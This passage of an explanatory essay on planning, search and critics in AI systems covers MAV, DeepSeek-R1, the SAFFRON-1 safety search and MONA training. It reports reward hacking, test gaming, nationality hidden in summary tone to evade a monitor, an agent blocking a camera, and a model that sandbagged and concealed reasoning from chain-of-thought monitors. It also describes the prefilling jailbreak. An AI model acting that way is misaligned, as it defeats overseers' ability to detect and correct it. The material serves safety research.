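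More search helps KataGo because a longer line eventually reaches the capture, where the rules of Go correct the critic's error. A wider beam search in mathematics gets no such correction, because the same verifier scores the extra candidates and makes the same kinds of errors. KataGo's mistake is also harmless in most games, since cyclic positions rarely arise unless an opponent steers towards them, whereas beam search itself selects for overrated steps on every problem.

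Coverage can overstate the usefulness of repeated sampling, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 32 solutions is right, even when nobody knows which. It is a fair measure where a program can check answers, as in code with good tests or formal proofs. Elsewhere, something still has to pick the answer, and if the same verifier does this, its errors affect the final choice. So the result shows that the beam search loses right solutions, but not that sampling would give a user more right answers.

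### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies on the value-model searches. One was to select candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with the verifier's score:

probability ∝ exp(score / temperature)

If scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to survive as one scoring 0 when the temperature is 0.1. The ratio falls to 2.7 at a temperature of 1 and to 1.1 at 10, where the choice is almost uniform.

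All three temperatures preserved valid candidates more often than strict ranking did. The improvement was at most 2 percentage points on GSM8K. On MATH it was 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.1 and 6.1 at 10, and on the unfamiliar level 5 problems it was 5.3 and 11.2. So on the harder problems, almost ignoring the verifier worked better than following it. This may be partly because a step counts as a success if just one of the eight candidates kept is valid. The highest-scoring candidates may resemble each other and share a mistake, while a random selection is likely to be more varied.

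The other remedy was to have the language model finish each candidate once and score the complete solution with the verifier. Using this score alone improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and 6 on unfamiliar level 4 problems. Averaging it equally with the original score was less effective, and slightly harmful on MATH. The same verifier produced both scores, so the gain came from scoring a finished solution instead of predicting how an unfinished one would turn out. However, this method requires generating a complete solution for every candidate at every step, which gives up much of the saving that beam search was meant to provide.

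These gains apply to individual selection steps, and Yu and colleagues present both remedies as preliminary. They did not test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce the verifier's errors. They also propose measuring the verifier's uncertainty, so that a search could follow the verifier's ranking where it is reliable and keep a wider range of candidates where it isn't.

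## Language models that carry out the search themselves

In the searches over text described earlier, an outside program keeps track of the candidates and a verifier scores them. A language model can also do these jobs itself. It can propose actions, predict the states they lead to and score those states, and with suitable training it can write out an entire search as one continuous text. Proposing, predicting, scoring and searching then all use the same weights, so it is harder to tell which of them supplies the foresight.

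*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to search with a language model. In external search, a conventional program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the language model for each new position. In internal search, the model itself writes the search tree in a single response.

### One model as policy, critic and world model

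Their model, MAV (multi-action-value), is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained it only on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position and lists moves available there, each with an estimated chance of winning. If the game is over, it writes the result instead. It therefore acts as world model and critic in the same response, and playing the move with the highest estimate turns it into a policy.

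The chess estimates come from Stockfish, as they did for the searchless chess network, but there are more of them, with 54.3 billion move scores from 3.1 billion positions. The team also trained MAV to end its output by naming the move Stockfish would play. This lets it finish won games, which the earlier network needed Stockfish to do.

MAV is a reliable world model for chess. In puzzle positions from Lichess, it updated the board correctly in practically every case and chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. On randomly generated boards, including some that no real game could reach, it did each of these 99.6 per cent of the time.

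### A tree search that calls the model

External search follows AlphaZero's procedure, except that MAV supplies the next position and the legal moves as well as the evaluations. MAV has no separate policy output here, so the program computes the prior from the move scores. It gives most of the probability to the five highest-scoring moves and spreads 5 per cent evenly over all legal ones. With 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets a prior of about 0.17 per cent.

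In the earlier AlphaZero example, the critic gave a high value to a good move that had a low prior. That mismatch can't arise here, because a score that is too low also produces a low prior. Evaluating the position after the move may still correct the mistake, but the search will be slow to reach that position.

The program discards any branch where MAV's output breaks the required format, which is why Schultz and colleagues describe the search as robust to hallucinations. But this check can't catch a correctly formatted board with a piece on the wrong square. At the 0.4 per cent error rate measured on the random boards, a search of 2,000 simulations would contain about eight wrong boards, plus any positions built on them.

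The next table shows how strength grows with the search budget. In each game, a basic tree search with random playouts is rated 0, so ratings from different games aren't comparable.

| Simulations per move | Average time per search | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 40 seconds | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 114 seconds | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
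| 500 | 187 seconds | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 378 seconds | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 729 seconds | 1707 | 1602 | – | – |

On the scale normally used for chess programs, MAV's rating rises from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. Beyond 100 simulations, each doubling adds about 50 points. Stockfish at its strongest setting reached 3474. But the scale comes from blitz games, and MAV with search would be far too slow to play them. Its longest searches took 12 minutes per move, while Stockfish had 2 seconds.

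Connect Four has the largest early gain, 244 points from the first 100 simulations, but some of this may not come from search. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search uses the single most likely score for each move, while the searching versions average over all the scores in MAV's prediction. In chess, switching from the most likely score to the average added 50 points on its own.

### A tree written out as text

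For internal search, Schultz and colleagues converted minimax trees into text and trained MAV to write such text. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to examine in each position. The model scores the moves in the starting position, writes out the position after each of the best ones, scores the replies there, and carries the results back to the starting position before naming its move.

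Suppose move A first scores 0.62 and move B 0.58. The model writes the position after A and finds that the opponent's best reply has a 0.55 chance of winning, so A is now worth 0.45. After B, the opponent's best reply has only a 0.10 chance, so B is worth 0.90 and the model chooses it. In a real example from the paper, MAV's first scores favoured a move to d6, but after following three lines one step further, the model switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

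The written tree had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. Playing strength rose with the number of tokens in the search, up to the largest setting tested, which was two steps deep and four moves wide. The team plotted this gain but didn't tabulate it. They stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the search texts hadn't taught the model to win quickly. The gain therefore can't be compared directly with the gain from external search.

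The search budget is also smaller in these tests. The largest tree covers about 21 positions (the start, 4 after it and 16 after those), compared with 100 to 2,000 simulations in external search. The team left trees three steps deep and five moves wide out of the training data because they were too long for the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once.

Wei and colleagues observe that tree search can either improve a single answer without changing the model or produce training data that adds lasting knowledge to the weights. AlphaZero's prior stores the results of searches, while a model trained to search internally also stores a search procedure that it can apply to positions that were not in its training data. Almost none of the positions MAV reached between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in training.

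### Reasoning learned from final answers

MAV copies a form of search that its designers laid out. Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, can develop something similar without examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one called R1-Zero. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting the working and the answer in the required format, but did not score the content of the working.

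For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each with a reward of 1, and all 16 have the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so training makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and useless steps in successful attempts more likely, although these errors should average out over many attempts.

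Training therefore needs no value network. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such a network is usually about as large as the language model and has to predict the final result from unfinished text, which is hard when the only reward comes at the end.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. This reverses the relocation question, because DeepSeek used no learned critic and the foresight ended up in the policy. The model's first sentence now depends on which openings led, during training, to right answers thousands of tokens later. The model also does more computation while answering, since its responses grew much longer.

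Whether this counts as search is less clear. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, and the use of "wait" increased sharply after step 8,000. But the team doubled the maximum response length at about that point, which may explain part of the jump. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses "in-context search" to mean making several attempts in one text, where the failed ones remain visible and can influence the next. It notes that researchers still don't know when this works better than drawing independent attempts from the base model.

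*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) argues that reasoning models usually commit to each next step without comparing alternatives, though it offers this as motivation for its method rather than as a finding. The method brings back an explicit critic by pausing the model after each step to estimate how likely several possible continuations are to succeed and how much computation each would take.

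### DeepSeek's trials of process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek also tried process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project, but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, summarises the reasons. For PRMs, the team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores highly without reasoning well, and that retraining the PRM to prevent this complicates the work.

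Tree search failed partly because it needed a value model that could score unfinished text in fine detail, and the team found this model hard to train. Without it, they couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's loop of search and training.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports reward hacking in a related case. When the team trained on a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. That reward model scored whole answers rather than individual reasoning steps, so the result supports the general worry about learned rewards more than the specific conclusion about PRMs.

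The failed trials show only that one capable team couldn't make these methods work for large-scale training in general reasoning. PRMs may still be useful for choosing among finished solutions, where the language model isn't being trained against the score. Even in training, Rahman and colleagues got better results from a PRM that explained its judgments than from checking final answers, though with a much smaller model and only in mathematics.

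MAV's results show that tree search can work with language models. But MAV had billions of move scores from Stockfish, while DeepSeek had no comparable source of scores for general reasoning. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a good value function for ordinary conversation.

### How training data shapes written reasoning in chess

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) tested how a model's earlier training affects the reasoning that reinforcement learning produces. The researchers started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general language model that played a legal move in only 8 per cent of test positions. They first trained copies on different kinds of chess text, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

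One set of texts contained only the best move in each position. Another contained the best line, four to six plies long, followed by the resulting change in Stockfish's evaluation. The main runs also included small amounts of other chess data. In the table, move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, so random legal moves would average 0.5. A larger language model rated the written reasoning from 1 to 10, averaging scores for effectiveness, efficiency and consistency with the move played.

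| Main training text | Legal moves | Move quality | Reasoning before reinforcement learning | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 98% | 0.82 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Best lines | 93% | 0.75 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 98% | 0.83 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The model trained on best moves learned to play well, but its reasoning stopped matching the moves it chose. In one example, it discussed moving the king and activating the rooks, then played a pawn move it hadn't mentioned. The share of moves named in its reasoning that were legal rose from 48 per cent before reinforcement learning to 83 per cent after, so checking the reasoning for factual errors would not have revealed the problem.

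Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model has strong chess ability in its weights but reasons poorly in words, so it may be justifying a move it has already chosen. Training on lines of play may instead teach it what follows from a move and how good the resulting position is. They didn't test either explanation inside the network, and they used only one base model.

The team also trained a copy on written-out tree searches, with branches, evaluations and abandoned lines. After reinforcement learning, its average move quality was 0.53, compared with 0.63 for a model trained on the same amount of best-line text. Most of the search text was stock phrases that a model soon learns to predict, so each token carried little information about chess.

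MAV, by contrast, succeeded with written search, but it could already track the board and score moves before training on search trees, and its trees used a compact notation. Most likely, training on written search helps a model combine evaluations it can already make, but does little for a model that can't make them.

### Which parts can still be tested separately

Most of the earlier tests still work in external search. Researchers can vary the number of simulations or replace the model's board updates with a game engine. Schultz and colleagues used a game engine in Hex because they hadn't trained MAV enough to track the board. But researchers can't retrain one part in isolation, because training the model to give better scores may also change its board updates. The prior can't provide independent evidence about foresight either, because the program computes it from the critic's scores.

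Researchers can still remove the tree from internal search by asking MAV for a depth of zero, which gives its direct answer. They can also check each board and score it writes against an engine. To test whether the final move depends on those scores, they could overwrite one partway through the search and let the model continue, much as activation patching replaces activations inside a network. The published experiments vary the size of the tree but not its contents, so they show that a longer search helps but not how closely the final move follows the written scores.

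An R1-type model has no separate output for its critic or its world model. If researchers cut its text short, they remove exploration, intermediate calculations and corrections together. They can add an outside PRM to score the steps, but the PRM's scores measure the quality of the text rather than the model's own estimate of what will succeed.

### Whether the written reasoning reveals the plan

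A model can earn a reward for its final answer without writing readable reasoning. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one solution. For R1, the team added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly reduced programming performance.

Readable text can also be incomplete or misleading, as in the chess study. If the reasoning doesn't match the move, the text leaves out something that determined the choice. A match is weaker evidence that the text explains the choice, because a model could choose a move within its layers, as Leela's network seems to do to some extent, and then write an argument to fit it.

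OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports a related decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, Astra. Monitorability here means how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

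These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can hide, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, the chain of thought remains most informative about long plans, which the model can't complete without writing intermediate steps. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper in which they called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

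Changes in architecture could move more of the plan out of the text. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. The Leela network studied earlier has 15 layers and appears to look no more than about seven moves ahead. Looping would allow a longer calculation with the same layers, and none of the extra steps would appear in the text. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to read.

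## Where safety measures can be placed

If auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning, they have to intervene elsewhere. In a search system, they can change the scorer, the prior, the search, the world model, or the training loop that copies the results of search into the networks. However, changing one of these can leave the same foresight intact in another.

### One harmful reward, five places to act

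The agent from the first example can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 10 on the third step. Suppose its designers discover that it earns the 10 by doing harm, so they want it to go left. The agent has an exact critic, a prior that favours "right", a correct world model and a three-step search that tries both actions. The table shows what it does after each change, depending on whether it runs the full search, compares the two actions with its critic, or follows its prior.

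| Change | Three-step search | One step plus critic | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | right | right | right |
| Retrain the critic to predict only the next reward | right | left | right |
| Retrain the prior to favour "left" | right | right | left |
| Set the 10 to 0 in the world model | left | right | right |
| Veto the harmful step in the search | left | right | right |
| Retrain both networks under the veto, then lift it | right | left | left |
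| Retrain both networks under the veto and keep it | left | left | left |

Changing a single part works in only one column. The three-step search reaches the 10 through the world model without using the critic, so a short-sighted critic does not affect it. The critic and the prior keep their stored results when designers change only the model or the search.

Retraining under a permanent veto works in every column, but only if the training includes the state after "right". An agent that always goes left never visits that state, so its critic would keep the old value of 9 there. MuZero's critic was probably unreliable for a similar reason after actions its agent rarely took.

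### Switching off the search

A planner can stay far-sighted even if operators switch off its search before deploying it. This happens in the example because the prior has stored the preference for "right". Real systems also keep much of their foresight without search, as MuZero did in most tasks.

Switching off the search also removes the part that responds fastest to corrections. For example, if the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, AlphaZero without its search would keep playing for checkmate until further training changed its prior.

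A cap on the search budget mainly limits plans that the system hasn't already learned. The cap may have to be very tight, since an eight-node search recovered many of the solutions that Leela's network drops. A cap also weakens useful plans as much as harmful ones.

### Changing the prior

In an AlphaZero-type search, lowering a move's prior delays the move without excluding it. Even a prior of zero may not be enough. Under the PUCT rule, an unvisited move with a prior of zero has a score of 0, so the search will try it once every other score is negative. In the earlier example with moves A and B, if A is worth −0.10 and has all the prior probability, its score after n visits is

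−0.10 + 1.25 × √n / (1 + n)

This first falls below 0 at n = 155, and the search then tries B. To guarantee that the search never tries B, the designers have to remove it from the list of available moves.

The prior is a stronger place to intervene in language-model search, because a step that the model never proposes can't enter the search. But users can push a model away from its trained responses. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It also describes the prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer as though it had already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. Other researchers had used this attack on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models with a 100 per cent success rate.

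### A safety score inside the search

A veto in the search removes any continuation that breaks a rule without changing the networks, but it can only remove steps that the search generates. Suppose the agent in the example searches two steps deep and its critic supplies the value 10 for the state where the search stops. The harmful third step is outside the search, but the critic's value includes that step's reward. The agent therefore computes 8.1 for "right" and moves right, and finds only later that the veto forbids its one remaining action. To prevent this, designers need a search deep enough to reach the harmful step, or a critic trained with the veto in force.

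A learned safety score can do a similar job in a search over text. Qiu and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3 8B under the prefilling attack. Their scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

Standard search methods did worse than simple sampling. With a budget of about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time against best-of-N, 70 per cent against beam search and 80 per cent against Monte Carlo tree search. Best-of-N calls the scorer once per finished answer, while the other two call it for many unfinished ones. When the team raised the number of continuations that beam search tried for each text from two to four, the attack's success rate fell from 78 to 56 per cent, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

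Their own method, SAFFRON-1, uses an action-value function, which rates every possible next token in one call. The team trained it on 4 million Llama Guard scores, each for a text cut off after a different token. At every step, the search considers tokens with high probability under the language model and keeps the continuations with the highest predicted safety. The next table compares the methods on two sets of harmful requests, with the same computing budget for every defence.

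| Defence | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

A wider search blocks still more attacks. On HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time when SAFFRON-1 kept one text at each step, 55.8 per cent when it kept 8, and 33.6 per cent when it kept 64, the widest search tested.

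The protection also disappears if someone runs the model without the search, which is the case shown in the "None" row. Qiu and colleagues therefore limit their method to closed models, whose owners control text generation. Safety training in the prior stays in the model's weights, but it also has drawbacks. With one such defence, 77 per cent of the answers began with the same refusal sentence.

The search can exploit the safety score too. Some tokens, including many from languages other than English, never occur in the scorer's training texts. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never changes one component of these tokens' scores from its arbitrary starting value. A search for the highest scores could therefore favour these tokens arbitrarily. The team sets the tokens' scores to minus infinity, which removes them from the search.

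That fix doesn't cover familiar tokens in unfamiliar combinations, where over-optimisation could still occur. A search that keeps 64 texts, considers 20 tokens for each and runs for 32 steps compares about 41,000 scores. If one score in 10,000 were a serious overestimate, the search would encounter about four per answer. The experiments show no sign of this problem, since the attack's success rate was still falling when the search kept 64 texts. But that attack does not take the scorer into account, and KataGo's defences held against known attacks before failing against newly trained ones.

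SAFFRON-1 adds little foresight about harm. Llama Guard scores the text written so far, and the new scorer predicts what that score would be after one more token. In the experiments, generation stopped after 32 tokens. A long, harmful plan whose steps each look harmless would probably score well at every step.

### What the world model leaves out

A veto works only if the description of each future state shows whether the harm has occurred. AlphaZero's search uses the exact board, but MuZero's uses only hidden states, which can omit anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies. In the earlier example of the red and blue rooms, a value-equivalent model can replace the two equally likely rooms with one invented state. If the designers want to forbid the red room, they can't base a veto on that state because it doesn't show which room the agent would be in.

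The designers could train the model to predict the forbidden event as well, treating it like another reward. The model would then have to predict a 50 per cent chance of entering the red room. But MuZero's predictions were worst for sequences of actions that its agent was unlikely to choose, so the model could fail to predict the harm in an unfamiliar plan.

### What training copies into the networks

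AlphaZero's prior learns to imitate its searches, so a harmful move that the search favours also gets a high prior. If operators add a veto only after training, that prior stays high. If the veto is in place during training, the search never visits the move, so its training target is zero and the prior learns to favour other moves.

A safety score's mistakes, like those of any learned reward, do more lasting harm in training than in a deployed search. Training against a safety check can also teach a system to evade it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money online and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch this. But if engineers penalise the agent during training whenever the scanner flags its code, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner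 misses it. *MONA* therefore warns against using a monitor as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning unless developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

### Shortening the horizon

Another option is to shorten the horizon of the scorer's training target. A lower discount factor gives distant rewards less weight, but they still count. In the example, the agent prefers "left" only when 10γ² is less than 1, which requires γ below about 0.32. With γ = 0.3, the distant 10 counts for 0.9, but a distant 100 would count for 9 and the agent would go right again. A hard limit gives rewards beyond it no weight, whatever their size.

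An agent with a very short horizon is useless for many tasks. For example, the drone from the first section would never leave the crowd to recharge its battery. An overseer can keep such an agent useful by scoring each action on how much it seems to help in the long run. Researchers call these scores approval, and call the training myopic when the agent maximises only the score for its current action. The agent is then a myopic actor, and the overseer takes the place of the critic.

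### Ngo and Shah on approval

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has little benefit for safety. A myopic agent can perform well on long tasks only if the overseer accurately predicts the consequences of its actions. The overseer then serves as a value function, whose scores reintroduce any danger in pursuing distant goals. For example, an overseer who approves of whatever will produce the most berries will also approve of gaining power and resources, because these help to collect berries.

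Ngo supported this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Define a reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. By the Bellman equation, M is then the optimal action-value function for R. In the running example, approvals of 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three steps on the right give rewards of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and finally 10. These are the original rewards, so a myopic agent trained on the approvals and a far-sighted one trained on the rewards have the same best policy.

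Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, accepted that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward. But he argued that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to, because the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles to collect points, which a person judging each action would not have approved of.

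Another participant in the exchange added that a dangerous policy would have to win many nearly independent approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer answers the same question about the same goal each time. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and the overseer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. The whole plan gets through once in 100,000 attempts if the errors are independent, but once in 10 if they all come from one mistaken belief.

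Shah thought their main disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He thought they often can, since most everyday decisions rely on habits and rules of thumb. He also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo was thinking of agents that find new strategies, as Go programs do. He thought nobody has rules of thumb for such strategies, so an overseer would have to predict the outcome. Shah conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

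They also discussed letting the overseer watch a whole episode before scoring its actions. This makes it easier to score the actions well. But if the early actions mislead the overseer about how well the episode went, the overseer will approve of those actions, and the agent will learn to repeat them.

Both agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking. If the scores depend on long-term consequences, an agent can earn high scores by working out those consequences itself. The look-ahead inside Leela's chess network is some evidence for this, because training compared the network's policy with a target one position at a time.

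### The MONA training rule

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

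MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Engineers apply the rule by cutting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and training as usual. A reward on the third step can then reinforce only the third action. If the overseer sees no benefit in "right" and gives it an approval of 0, the agent compares 0 with 1 and goes left, no matter how often it collected the 10 in training. If the overseer foresees the 10, welcomes it, and gives "right" an approval of 8.1, the agent goes right.

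In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast two ways an agent can acquire foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimisation, which passes later rewards back to earlier actions whether or not anyone understands the connection. With the MONA method, it comes only from the overseer, so the agent has a reason to learn a long plan only if the overseer expects each step to help.

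The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval for each action equals the optimal value of the state that follows. This is the textbook result about one-step choosers, with the overseer's judgement as the value function. MONA deliberately moves far-sightedness from the actor to the overseer. The overseer must score an action without observing its consequences, whereas an ordinary critic learns its values from what happened, including the results of hacks.

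The team also analysed the agent's incentives with causal diagrams. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward. Under MONA, it can gain only by influencing the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that step, so it may still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current action.

### Three test environments

In the main experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same feedback at every step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

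In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times with a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests.

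The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because the model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The team believes this affected how the model explored and learned, so the result may not apply directly to normal use.

In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The team built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

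Ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions and almost no penalties. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA stayed close to the 0.4 limit, and the swap did not affect its performance.

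The monitor did not cause the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. The team suspects the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it records a box going in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the released data for neural-network agents, those given ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases. Agents trained with MONA never cheated, and they did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. MONA also corrected an agent that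 always cheated at the start of training, so it can work even when an agent has already learned to cheat.

In the grid, the team also varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and longer horizons led to more cheating. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some settings still gave good performance without cheating. The trade-off isn't always this regular. In a small artificial problem in the paper, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

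All three environments contain a hack that agents learn under ordinary training. The team also built an auction game in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low, but the agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a second copy of the model, which they did not train, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The hacking returned, with the agent learning to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decisions, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead. This supports Ngo's warning about overseers who wait for the results.

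The rule against using outcomes excludes process reward models such as Math-Shepherd, whose step labels depend on final answers. Human labels like those Lightman and colleagues collected would be acceptable, as long as training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, overseers judge whether an action would help them finish the task in their own way, but then the agent gains nothing from plans the overseers couldn't carry out. The main experiments used a looser standard, in which overseers predict how useful an action will be to an agent that continues by its own methods.

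Overseers could also delegate the prediction, for instance to a betting market. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the hack. Simulating the rest of the task is even riskier. In the most extreme case, the overseer runs the real episode to the end and scores each action by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

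### What MONA costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less training reward than one trained normally, because it doesn't maximise total reward. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused.

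An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. The paper proves that if the approvals come from an expert's value function, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. But nobody has measured how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary tasks that contain no obvious hack. The team preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of 2025 and proposed MONA for much more capable ones.

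Hacks that fit into a single step remain possible. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this. Designers can make steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but the overseer then has more steps to score.

A reader of the blog post worried that an agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The reply was that many mistakes would correct themselves. For example, if the task is to book a table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the overseer can then approve a click back to the previous page. This is plausible for mistakes that are easy to spot and reverse, but it doesn't help when the overseer has a lasting misconception, as in the example of the five correlated errors.

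MONA also doesn't guarantee that the trained agent lacks long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its future and choose a single action that commits later versions of itself to a plan. Training wouldn't reward this, but it might not remove the tendency. They attribute the concern largely to discussions such as Ngo's. Developers could also reintroduce long horizons unintentionally, for example by training a hundred agents myopically and then selecting those with the best results over a month.

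### Learned approval

The Camera Dropbox experiments took their approval from the value function of an agent that already performed the task correctly. Nobody has such a function for real tasks, so an overseer would often be a learned model that makes errors. Heath, an independent researcher, tested a learned overseer by training two simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. He used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

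The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the original approval. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may only reflect poor training. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were tried only once.

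We don't yet know whether a learned overseer can teach an agent a task without also teaching it the hack. Only runs long enough for the agent to master the task could answer this.
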